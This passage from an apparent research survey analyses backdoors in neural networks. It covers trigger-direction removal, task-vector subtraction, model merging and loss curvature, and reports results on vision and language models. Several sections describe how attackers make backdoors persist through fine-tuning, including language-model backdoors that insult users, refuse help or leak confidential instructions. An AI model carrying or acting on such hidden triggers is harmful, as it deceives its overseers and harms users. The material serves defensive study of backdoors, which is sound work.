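The subtracted term is the part of each matrix's output that lies along $\hat r$, so the new matrices have no output in that direction. The table shows averages, in per cent. The last column is accuracy on triggered pictures, measured against their true labels.

| Data set | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after | Accuracy on triggered pictures before → after |
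|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 | 2.3 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 2.6 → 51.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.0 → 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 | 0.8 → 56.4 |

ASR fell below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, which accounts for the higher average on that dataset. Accuracy on triggered images stayed below clean accuracy, at least partly because the triggers distort the images.

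This is good evidence that the backdoor depends on one direction in the activations and that clean classification hardly uses it. The result also holds for WaNet, whose linearity score in ResNet-18 was only 0.82. A network can therefore have an effective linear trigger direction even if its neurons don't respond especially linearly to noise, though the two experiments used different architectures.

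The direction's effectiveness varies with depth. For fixed patterns, adding it to all tokens caused the attack from the earliest layers onward. For WaNet and other image-dependent triggers, one average direction did not reach the original ASR in early layers. The class token usually carried little of the trigger at first, then acquired it over two or three layers. This happened earlier for faint triggers such as WaNet and SSBA than for visible fixed ones. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that each patch contains enough evidence of a faint trigger for the network to detect it, whereas detecting a fixed pattern depends more on position.

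Adversarial examples gave some independent support. The team searched for tiny changes to triggered pictures that would alter the model's predictions, without using the trigger direction. In later layers, these changes moved the class token against the trigger direction, often with a cosine below −0.5, even when the picture did not return to its original class.

Because calculating $r$ requires the trigger, the team presents the method as a way of studying backdoors, not as a defence.

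For the geometry of weight space, the edit is useful because it defines a straight path from a backdoored network to one whose backdoor usually no longer works:

$$W(t) = W - t\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At position $t$, each edited matrix writes only a fraction $1-t$ of its original output along $\hat r$. The two ends of the path have nearly the same clean accuracy but very different ASR, much like the two ends of a line between a backdoored and a purified model. Karayalçin and colleagues tested only the end at $t=1$. Measuring the clean and trigger losses along the path would show whether the attack fades gradually or collapses early. Comparing the subtracted weights with the clean gradients at $t=0$ would test whether a backdoor with a separate direction in the activations also has a direction in the weights that is perpendicular to those gradients.

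## Trigger directions and what merging shows about them

Karayalçin and colleagues removed backdoors by cancelling one direction in a network's activations. Other researchers look for such a direction in the weights. If one exists, subtracting a single vector from a backdoored network's weights would remove the attack without changing the network's other behavior.

The idea comes from task arithmetic, which edits pretrained networks by adding and subtracting differences between weights. Let $W_{\text{pre}}$ be the weights of a pretrained network and $W_k$ its weights after fine-tuning on task $k$. The task vector is

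$$\tau_k = W_k - W_{\text{pre}}.$$

Adding the vectors of two tasks to $W_{\text{pre}}$ often gives a network that can do both, and subtracting a task's vector makes the network worse at that task. A backdoor can also be treated as a task, in which the network gives the attacker's label to pictures containing the trigger. The vector for this task is a trigger vector.

### Weight disentanglement

This arithmetic works only if the vectors don't interfere with each other. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the required property weight disentanglement. For two tasks whose inputs come from separate sets $D_1$ and $D_2$, it requires that

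$$f(x;\,W_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2) = \begin{cases} f(x;\,W_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_1\tau_1) & x \in D_1\\ f(x;\,W_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_2\tau_2) & x \in D_2\\ f(x;\,W_{\text{pre}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for some range of the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. They measure departures from this with the disentanglement error,

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_k}\Big[\text{dist}\big(f(x;\,W_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_k\tau_k),\; f(x;\,W_{\text{pre}}+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\Big],$$

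where dist is 1 if the two networks predict different labels and 0 if they agree. The error therefore runs from 0 to 2. For pairs of ordinary tasks in CLIP, it was low near the pretrained weights and rose once the coefficients exceeded 1. A low error doesn't mean that the network does either task well, only that each vector leaves the other's predictions alone.

This is a property of what the network computes, which is different from whether the vectors are perpendicular. In the two-weight model, start from $(0,0)$ and take $(1,0)$ as the clean vector and $(0,\,1.6)$ as the trigger vector. These are perpendicular, and the trigger vector has no effect on clean pictures. But the clean vector affects triggered pictures, because they still have ordinary content. On a triggered picture with $x=-1$, the score is 1.6 with the trigger vector alone and 0.6 with both. The prediction stays the same,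 so this picture adds no error to $\xi$. If we double the clean vector, the score becomes $-0.4$ and the prediction changes.

Subtracting the trigger vector can also be harmless when it isn't perpendicular to the clean vector. Suppose clean training had moved $v$ too, so that the clean vector was $(1,\,0.5)$. The angle between the two vectors would be 63°, but subtracting the trigger vector would still change nothing on clean pictures.

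*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) works out which angle matters when a network is approximately linear in its weights. As in the theorem about perpendicular clean updates, a task vector has to be perpendicular to the output gradients on the other task's inputs, not to the other task's vector. This condition is only a guide for CLIP, whose fine-tuning isn't close to linear. When Ortiz-Jimenez's team added eight task vectors to the smallest CLIP model they tested, average accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 57.1% in the linear approximation of the same network.

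Liu and colleagues regard perpendicular weights as a by-product of a network using different features for different tasks, not as the direct cause of disentanglement. They trained networks with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update to be perpendicular and of length 1. On the largest CLIP model, this raised accuracy on eight merged tasks from 84.07% to 88.23%. But the penalty controls the size of the update as well as its angles, and smaller updates also interfere less, so the gain can't be attributed to the angles alone.

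### Estimating and subtracting a trigger vector

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, proposed that clean and triggered behaviour are disentangled in large pretrained vision models. Their repair method takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune the backdoored weights $W_b$ on a small set of triggered pictures, all with the attacker's label.
2. Subtract $W_b$ from the new weights to get an estimated trigger vector $\hat\tau$.
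3. Move the original backdoored network the other way, to $W_b - \alpha\hat\tau$, and choose $\alpha$ on a validation set.

The extra training strengthens the backdoor, and the repair moves the weights in the opposite direction. In the main experiments, the team fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 on data with 3% poisoned images and used 2,000 triggered images to estimate the vector. The table shows clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent, before and after subtraction. SUN397 is a set of scene photographs in 397 classes.

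| Data set | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | BadNets | 74.43 → 70.68 | 91.40 → 1.25 |
| SUN397 | Blended | 74.72 → 73.36 | 99.92 → 0.00 |
| SUN397 | WaNet | 74.71 → 73.31 | 99.62 → 0.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | 88.77 → 85.61 | 99.96 → 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blended | 88.71 → 85.17 | 99.98 → 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | 88.66 → 87.61 | 99.72 → 0.04 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 67.23 → 63.85 | 93.56 → 1.96 |
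| ImageNet | Blended | 67.50 → 66.06 | 99.91 → 0.00 |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 67.64 → 65.77 | 99.86 → 0.00 |

Subtraction removed at least 97.9% of the original ASR in every case. It lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points on average, or about 3% of the starting value (the team reports 4% in its summary). The WaNet results may be weak evidence about warps, because the team left out the randomly warped training images that Nguyen and Tran added to stop networks from learning pixel-level artefacts.

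Ordinary tasks are harder to subtract than backdoors. Ortiz-Jimenez's team subtracted the vectors of eight tasks from the same CLIP model, one at a time, while keeping 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the subtracted task only fell from 48.4% to 24.0%.

The low ASR may have a more mundane explanation. Every image used to estimate the vector has the same label, so fine-tuning might simply teach the network to favour that label on all images. Subtracting the vector would then make the network avoid the label altogether. Clean accuracy would barely drop, since the target is one class in 100 on CIFAR-100 and one in 1,000 on ImageNet.

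A transfer experiment makes this explanation unlikely. Abdelraheem and colleagues estimated trigger vectors on ImageNet models whose target was "orange" and subtracted them from SUN397 models with the same trigger but the target "river". ASR fell from 91.20% to 0.99% for BadNets and from 99.80% to 1.72% for WaNet. A vector that only suppressed "orange" could not have stopped attacks that target "river". For Blended, ASR fell to 5.08%, but clean accuracy also fell by 12 points, so that vector affected a good deal besides the trigger response. On CIFAR-100 models, which had the same trigger and target as the ImageNet models, ASR dropped below 0.6% for all three attacks.

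All these models had started from the same CLIP weights, which probably kept their neurons in much the same order.

The method also worked on two other pretrained networks, but with a larger loss of accuracy. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained on pictures and captions, clean accuracy with BadNets on SUN397 fell from 76.99% to 67.48%, and an ASR of 5.11% remained. A vision transformer pretrained without captions lost about 5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, while its ASR fell to nearly zero.

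### What the disentanglement test can detect

To test disentanglement directly, Abdelraheem and colleagues needed a clean vector as well as a trigger vector. They found the coefficient $\alpha^*$ at which ASR reaches zero, took $\alpha^*\hat\tau$ as the trigger vector, and defined the clean vector as the rest of the change since pretraining:

$$\hat\tau_c = (W_b - W_{\text{pre}}) - \alpha^*\hat\tau.$$

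Maps of the disentanglement error showed a large region of low error at the centre, but this follows partly from the definitions. With both coefficients at zero, every network being compared is the pretrained one, so the error has to be zero. With both at 1, adding the two vectors to the pretrained network gives the backdoored network. The clean half of the error then compares the backdoored network with the repaired one on clean pictures, which largely repeats the accuracy result in the table.

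The triggered half of the error at that point is more informative. It compares the backdoored network with the pretrained network plus the trigger vector alone. If the two networks agree on triggered pictures, the vector is enough to plant the backdoor in a network that never saw poisoned data. The published error adds the two halves, so it would help to see the triggered half separately.

Even a disentanglement error of zero wouldn't show that the clean vector is free of the backdoor. In the two-weight model, take $(0,0)$ as the pretrained weights and $(1,\,1.6)$ as the backdoored ones. Subtracting the trigger vector $(0,\,0.7)$ leaves a "clean" vector of $(1,\,0.9)$, where the attack fails but more than half of the trigger response remains. The disentanglement error with both coefficients at 1 is still zero. On clean pictures the trigger weight has no effect, and on a triggered picture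 with $x=-1$ the score is 0.7 with the trigger vector alone and 0.6 with both vectors, so the prediction is the same.

Min and colleagues' retuning attack could expose such a remainder, because a network at $v=0.9$ would recover its backdoor almost at once. Another check would be to replace the remainder with a clean vector from a separate network fine-tuned on the same pictures without the poison.

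Taken literally, the definition also implies a result that a defender doesn't want. If only the trigger vector may affect the network's answers on triggered pictures, then removing it should leave the pretrained network's answers on those pictures, without anything learned in fine-tuning. A good repair would also apply what the network learned in fine-tuning to triggered pictures. Both outcomes are compatible with low ASR and high clean accuracy, but accuracy on triggered pictures would distinguish them.

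### How much depends on knowing the trigger

A defender who has the real trigger has several ways to find a direction in weight space that removes the backdoor. One is to follow the straight line from a backdoored network to any of Min and colleagues' purified models, along which clean error barely rises. The trigger vector has the added advantages that it can be estimated from triggered pictures alone and that it transfers.

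Abdelraheem and colleagues also compared subtraction with gradient ascent, which trains the network to do badly on the triggered pictures. For this test they backdoored all of CLIP, using 500,000 captioned pictures, 1,500 of them poisoned. For Blended, gradient ascent cut ASR from 99.67% to 0.01% and subtraction cut it to 0.09%, at nearly equal clean accuracy. For BadNets, gradient ascent cut it to 7.95% and subtraction to 0.38%. Gradient ascent was less stable, and clean accuracy often fell sharply if it ran for too long. But it worked early on, so subtracting the trigger vector isn't the only way out of the backdoored region.

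To test the case where a defender doesn't know the trigger, the team used DECREE, a method that searches for a small pattern that makes a suspect network represent all pictures alike. They then estimated the vector from pictures containing this pattern. On ViT-B/32, ASR still fell below 1% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but the vectors were less precise. Clean accuracy after removing Blended was 55.56%, compared with 60.46% when the vector was estimated with the real trigger. DECREE did not detect BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, so the team could not estimate a vector for it.

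With real triggers, a larger model gave a cleaner separation. For the three standard attacks, subtraction lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points on ViT-B/32 and by at most 0.7 on ViT-L/14. Ortiz-Jimenez's team likewise found that larger CLIP models are more disentangled for ordinary tasks.

### A paper that finds task vectors entangled

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, view subtraction much less favourably. They argue that subtracting a task vector damages the rest of the network because the vector's effect isn't confined to the data it is supposed to remove. They replace subtraction's straight path with a quadratic Bezier curve from the original network to a roughly repaired one, and train the middle point to keep loss low on the retained data and high on the data to be forgotten.

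The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because those experiments tested a different kind of forgetting. In one of the two settings, the network has to forget a random 10% of its training pictures. Those pictures look just like the ones it keeps, so the inputs don't split into the separate sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that the definition of disentanglement requires. In the other, it forgets a whole class, which still shares edges, textures and shapes with the remaining classes.

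A trigger is easier to separate because it adds something to its pictures that clean pictures lack. Shi and Wang are right that nothing guarantees a local effect, and the 12 points lost when the Blended vector moved to SUN397 show that a backdoor can be entangled. But Shi and Wang's experiments don't show that trigger vectors are generally entangled, and the CLIP experiments don't show that subtraction is safe for other kinds of forgetting.

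### Averaging as a test of shared directions

Merging lets us examine trigger directions without estimating them. As in the two-weight model, averaging should weaken an attack that only one of the networks learned and preserve an attack that all of them learned along the same direction. If the networks start from the same pretrained weights, the average also keeps any response already present in $W_{\text{pre}}$.

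This reasoning assumes that averaging weights roughly averages what the networks compute. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, bound the error for two networks with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ and any smooth output or internal feature $f$:

$$\big\|f\big((1-\alpha)W_1+\alpha W_2\big) - (1-\alpha)f(W_1) - \alpha f(W_2)\big\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|W_2-W_1\|^2.$$

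Here $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the feature curves along the line. Doubling the distance between the networks quadruples the bound. Networks fine-tuned from the same weights tend to stay close together, which is why merging experiments nearly always use them.

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, tested averaging on language models. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a different backdoor in each of five copies by poisoning 20% of the training data. All five backdoors targeted the label "negative". The table shows the ASR for each trigger, in per cent.

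| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models | All five plus a clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of the label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

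Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%. The last column is the baseline for ASR, since an altered review can fool a clean model too and a repair can't be expected to bring ASR to zero. Compared with that baseline, the backdoors are weakened at half their original weight and mostly gone at a sixth.

Averaging the five backdoored models removed most of each attack, even with no clean model in the average. All five attacks had the same target, "negative", so averaging would have preserved the backdoors if each had consisted mainly of a general push towards that target. Most of each backdoor's effect must therefore have come from the parts specific to its trigger.

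Arora and colleagues also averaged a backdoored model with one clean model trained on a different set of reviews. For the inserted-sentence trigger, ASR was 99.4% when the clean model was trained on reviews from the film site IMDB and 23.9% when it was trained on Amazon reviews. The backdoored model made up half of the average both times, so ASR depended on how the clean model's weights responded to the altered text, as well as on the share of backdoored models.

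Training length also affected ASR. In one test, ASR remained at 67.3%, considerably higher than with other combinations, when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and the clean one for three. A model that trains longer usually moves further from the pretrained weights, so its vector makes up more of the average.

### Backdoors that survive merging

Merging also dilutes ordinary triggers in image classifiers. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that existing backdoors had an ASR below 20% after one backdoored CLIP model was merged with clean ones, because merging scales down each model's task vector. Their own attack, BadMerging, kept an ASR above 90%.

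A single contributor's backdoor can survive merging even though averaging dilutes whatever only one model has. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this survival to the pretrained network. BadMerging's triggers affect that network before fine-tuning, and they still have an effect after a merge of only clean models. BadNets triggers have no effect unless one of the merged models is backdoored. So part of the response to a BadMerging trigger lies in $W_{\text{pre}}$, which every model shares and averaging does not change. This is consistent with dilution, but it also means that subtracting the contributor's task vector need not remove the whole response.

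They then averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, all fine-tuned on the same task. The table gives ASR in per cent, including for versions of both attacks they had strengthened to withstand merging.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| BadNets, strengthened | 12.23 | 29.45 |
| BadMerging | 27.29 | 84.01 |
| BadMerging, strengthened | 97.21 | 99.99 |

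The strengthened BadNets attack partly survived at a tenth of its original weight, although its trigger has no effect on clean models. A strong enough response in one model can also survive dilution, so survival does not prove a shared direction.

Averaging several models that had separately learned the same ordinary trigger would directly test the other half of the prediction. The attack should survive at full strength if the models learned the trigger along a common direction, but fade, as it did with Arora's five different triggers, if each learned it along a different direction.

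### Do different backdoors share a direction?

Pawlak and colleagues looked for a common direction by comparing what they call backdoor vectors. A backdoor vector is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean one fine-tuned on the same task,

$$b = W_{\text{backdoored}} - W_{\text{clean}}.$$

The vector $b$ differs from Abdelraheem's trigger vector, which comes from training a single network further. Adding more of $b$ to the clean model raised ASR sharply and left clean accuracy steady.

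Backdoor vectors from different BadMerging attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.60 to 0.72, depending on the data set, while those from BadNets attacks had a similarity of 0.39 to 0.47. Ordinary task vectors from the same task had a similarity of 0.54 to 0.56. Pawlak and colleagues take the high values for BadMerging as a sign that such backdoors share a structure.

Similarities around 0.5 are evidence of a common backdoor direction only if we subtract a different clean model for each vector. Suppose three fine-tuned models differ only by random noise of equal size. If we subtract the third from each of the other two, its noise appears in both differences, which alone gives them a cosine of 0.5. Differences between pairs of clean models would provide the right baseline for these figures.

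Backdoor vectors were also about as spread out over the weights as ordinary task vectors. On a scale where 0 means evenly spread and 1 means concentrated in a single weight, the BadNets vectors and the task vectors both scored 0.33 on CIFAR-100. Either the backdoor involves a large share of the weights, or random differences between training runs hide a change concentrated in fewer weights.

If backdoors shared a direction, a defender could remove them by subtracting one generic vector, without knowing the trigger. Pawlak and colleagues made such a vector from a plain white square and subtracted it from merged models containing BadMerging. Their results show a small overlap between this vector and the backdoor. ASR fell from 27.29% to 20.65% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.01% to 66.83% on ImageNet100, while accuracy fell by less than half a point. Against the strengthened attack on ImageNet100,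 ASR fell only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

Zhu and colleagues tried the generic vector on a merger of six CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different task. BadMerging's attack success rate fell from 98.42% to 64.18%, and average clean accuracy fell from 63.62% to 42.85%. They attribute these results to the difficulty of separating the weights used by the backdoor from those used by the clean tasks.

The poor result may be due more to the generic vector than to the weights, however. When Abdelraheem's team estimated a vector for the actual BadMerging trigger and subtracted it from a merged model, ASR fell to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell only from 74.02% to 73.50%. The merged tasks weren't identical, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable with those for the generic vector, but the difference is too large to ignore.

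Zhu's team used another method, which didn't require knowing the trigger. They fine-tuned a separate network from the same pretrained weights to resist altered images, then moved the merged model along the straight line towards it. ASR fell to 0.49% and clean accuracy to 58.67%. This direction isn't the reverse of any known backdoor vector, so the result is further evidence that several directions lead away from the same backdoor.

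### One removable direction, and the shared starting point

There is good evidence that a backdoor in a pretrained vision model has at least one direction in weight space along which the attack disappears before clean accuracy drops much. The evidence is strongest when the defender has the trigger. It doesn't follow that this is the only such direction, that different backdoors share it, or that subtracting it removes all of the trigger response.

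All of the networks that Abdelraheem's team repaired began from pretrained weights, and pretraining matters for task arithmetic. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained a vision transformer on each of eight tasks, starting from the same random weights. The separate networks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding their task vectors produced a network with 5.5% accuracy, barely above the untrained network's 5.3%. Disentanglement between those tasks therefore evidently comes from pretraining.

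That result concerns adding vectors over the long distance from random weights to trained ones. Removing a backdoor from a single network takes a much shorter step from the backdoored weights, so it might not need pretraining. Transferring a vector between networks is more likely to need a shared starting point. Without one, the networks' neurons are in different orders, so a vector from one network would change unrelated neurons in the other.

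Researchers could separate these two requirements by training two networks from different random weights with the same trigger, estimating a trigger vector for each, and subtracting each vector first from its own network and then from the other. If subtraction worked only within a network, they could repeat the transfer after matching the neurons with Ainsworth and colleagues' methods. Success would then mean that the two networks had learned the same trigger direction in different coordinates, and that a shared pretrained start had only kept the coordinates aligned.

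## Curvature around backdoored solutions and their persistence

Subtracting a trigger vector removes a backdoor only if the step is long enough, and later fine-tuning may not move the network that far. How far the weights can move before the backdoor fails depends partly on how steeply the backdoor loss rises around them. Several groups have measured this curvature, and some attackers have tried to change it.

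### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights, describes this curvature. At a minimum, its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

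Suppose fine-tuning moves a backdoored network from $W$ to $W+\delta$. For small moves, the backdoor loss becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(W+\delta) \approx L_{\text{backdoor}}(W) + g_b\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_b\,\delta,$$

where $g_b$ and $H_b$ are the gradient and Hessian of the backdoor loss. The middle term vanishes when the move is perpendicular to the backdoor gradient, the case that Zhang and colleagues' theory covers. The last term is at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is 100, a move of length 0.1 adds at most 0.5 to the loss through this term, and a move of length 0.3 adds at most 4.5. It may add far less, because fine-tuning need not follow the steepest direction. A backdoor can therefore persist because the surface is flat, because the network moves only a short way, or because it moves in a harmless direction.

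Each loss has its own Hessian. In the two-weight model, with the weights in the order $(w,v)$, they are

$$H_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{backdoor}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Along the trigger weight $v$, the clean loss has no curvature and the backdoor loss has a curvature of 1. A model can thus be in a flat valley of the clean loss while its backdoor loss curves upwards in the same direction, so calling a minimum "flat" is ambiguous unless we specify the loss. Neither Hessian depends on $w$ or $v$, so in this example the curvature is the same at the backdoored model as at the clean one.

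Measured sharpness can also change when the function doesn't. Suppose a ReLU neuron with incoming weight $b$ and outgoing weight $a$, both positive, should output 1 when its input is 1. The squared loss is $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, and at any minimum the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, is $a^2+b^2$. This is 2 when $a=b=1$ and about 100 when $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, although the neuron computes the same function in both cases. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals to a standard size, also allows curvature to change in this way. Doubling the weights that feed a normalised layer leaves the output unchanged but cuts the curvature in those weights to a quarter. A difference in $\lambda_{\max}$ between two networks may therefore reflect only the scale of their weights.

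### From a backdoored network to its fine-tuned copy

In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) interpolated linearly between the weights of ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor and those of copies fine-tuned on clean images. Clean loss and clean accuracy hardly changed. Backdoor loss rose gradually toward the fine-tuned weights, where the attack success rate fell to nearly zero.

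Min and colleagues plotted backdoor error along similar lines in weight space and interpreted its abrupt rise as a barrier. The gradual rise in backdoor loss supports the simpler interpretation that fine-tuning climbs a slope in the backdoor loss while staying in the clean-loss basin. However, the repair methods were different, so the backdoor loss may not rise gradually along Min and colleagues' lines.

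How far a network climbs the slope depends on the size of the training steps. On the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, fine-tuning at one learning rate left the BadNets backdoor with an ASR of 93.31%, while doubling that rate reduced the ASR to 3.09%.

Pham and colleagues then trained networks whose backdoors would survive fine-tuning. They used sharpness-aware minimization to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss on the poisoned training data. They also added a second stage of training on clean images, which simulates the defender's fine-tuning while preserving the backdoor. Everywhere on the line between such a network and its fine-tuned copy, backdoor loss stayed low and ASR stayed high.

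They also tested each idea on its own. The table shows ASR (%) after four repairs of a BadNets network trained on CIFAR-10.

| How the attacker trained the network | Fine-tuning, lower rate | Fine-tuning, higher rate | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14.08 | 1.79 | 1.21 | 2.50 |
| Flatness only | 28.60 | 3.14 | 0.72 | 99.99 |
| Second stage only | 96.31 | 40.52 | 80.00 | 6.13 |
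| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Seeking flatness alone did little against the first three repairs but made a complete difference against FT-SAM, perhaps because FT-SAM searches for a flat minimum and the network is already in one. The second stage shows the opposite pattern. Judging by the table, the paper's title overstates the role of flatness, which matters a great deal when combined with the second stage but isn't enough by itself to make a backdoor persist.

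There is also some doubt about why the combination works. Pham and colleagues found that early in fine-tuning, gradients were much larger in ordinary backdoored networks than in the resistant ones. Smaller gradients produce smaller weight updates, so a resistant network might keep its backdoor because its weights barely change, even if the backdoor loss around it is just as steep.

Their results on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fit this explanation. FT-SAM cut the ASR of the Blended attack to 1.41% in an ordinary network, but only to 46.79% in a resistant one. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 66% in the ordinary network and from 88% to 83% in the resistant one, so the repair seems to have disturbed the ordinary network much more. One could measure how much of the persistence is due to flatness by moving each network the same distance in its own fine-tuning direction and comparing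 the rise in backdoor loss.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, provides independent evidence that the distance matters. It found that as attackers poison more of the data, ASR after fine-tuning first increases and then drops sharply. When the label-consistent attack poisoned 5% of the data, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean pictures correctly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning barely changed how its neurons responded to the trigger. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and those responses changed much more. As with SIG in Peng and colleagues' re-test, the backdoor was easier to remove when the network could still learn from clean pictures.

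### Narrow basins in language models

Backdoors in language models often fade when a user fine-tunes the model for another purpose. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for a geometric reason. They planted backdoors in three small open models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights, by adding triggered examples to a training set of instructions and answers. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a single word and a topic of conversation. The backdoored behaviours included insulting the user and refusing to help.

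They then shifted the weights of a backdoored model along two perpendicular directions and plotted the backdoor loss. They use "basin" to mean the region of low backdoor loss around a single solution. Ordinary poisoning often left the model in a narrow, sharp basin, and even the modest weight changes from later fine-tuning could move the model out of it.

To test this explanation, they trained backdoors in broader basins and fine-tuned the models on film reviews, arithmetic problems or general instructions, none of which contained the trigger. ASR stayed high across the models and attacks, and the models still did well on ordinary tasks. This is better evidence for the role of width than the plots, because the researchers changed the basin and then observed persistence. As with Pham and colleagues' networks, though, it matters whether the models drifted equally far.

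*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* also criticises ordinary sharpness-aware minimization as a way to make backdoors last. At each step, that method moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in a direction that increases the loss, then trains the network to have low loss there. The distance limit treats all weights equally. According to the paper, a backdoor depends on a few very sensitive directions, so in a model with a billion weights, too little of the move is along those directions. The paper proposes allowing larger moves in weights with high Fisher information, where a small change alters the model's log-probabilities most.

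The uphill move is $\rho\,g/\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss, so it isn't spread evenly over the weights. If the backdoor dominated the gradient, it would also dominate the move. The criticism therefore applies when clean examples supply most of the gradient, which is likely once a model has learned its trigger well. In Pham and colleagues' table, flatness alone gave little protection against ordinary fine-tuning, which is consistent with this.

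A single direction in weight space can involve every weight in a network. The idea of a few sensitive directions is therefore consistent with Pawlak and colleagues' finding that backdoor vectors are spread over about as many weights as ordinary task vectors.

A landscape plot shows only two of a network's millions of directions, so it can miss the steep ones. The average curvature along a random direction is the trace divided by the number of weights. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) reports a trace of 6,626 and a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 574 for a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. With about 11 million weights, the average curvature is 0.0006, nearly a million times smaller than the largest, so a plot along random directions would look almost flat. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports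 the same contrast for language models, where larger models tolerate random weight changes better but remain sharp in the worst directions. A narrow basin in a plot is therefore informative, but a plot that shows a broad basin may have missed the steep directions.

Some language-model backdoors partly survive fine-tuning without any special flattening of the loss landscape. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by input length that makes the model reveal its confidential instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on news classification, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the new task was within 0.2 points of a clean model's.

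The gradient term in the expansion can also make a backdoor persist, independently of curvature. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) analyses triggers chosen so that the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions, which lets fine-tuning preserve or even strengthen the attack. Such a backdoor could survive in a sharp basin, because fine-tuning moves the model along the basin's floor or further down.

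### Flattening the clean loss to remove a backdoor

Defenders use sharpness-aware minimization as well. FT-SAM, the repair method in the last column of the table above, comes from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. It solves

$$\min_W\;\max_{\epsilon}\;L_{\text{clean}}(W+\epsilon) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \left(\frac{\epsilon_i}{W_i}\right)^2 \le \rho^2 .$$

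Here $\epsilon$ is a temporary change to the weights. The limit applies to each change relative to the size of its weight, so larger weights can change more. This also deals with the rescaling problem for single neurons, because raising both $a$ and $b$ by 10% has the same effect on $ab$ whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1.

FT-SAM targets large weights because, in the last convolutional layer of backdoored networks, the neurons whose activations changed most when a trigger appeared tended to have large weight norms. In a ResNet-18 with a Blended backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning changed those norms only slightly, and ASR fell from 97.71% to 82.22%. FT-SAM changed these neurons much more. When Karim and colleagues later tested FT-SAM against Blended in a similar network, ASR fell from 100% to 2.13%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.11% to 88.93%.

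FT-SAM clearly works against ordinary backdoors, but flatness may not be the reason. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly moves the weights on clean images that the network already fits. FT-SAM first shifts the weights in a direction that increases the loss, and correcting the resulting errors moves the network further. It might therefore succeed because it takes larger steps in the neurons that carry the backdoor, with a flatter clean loss as a by-product.

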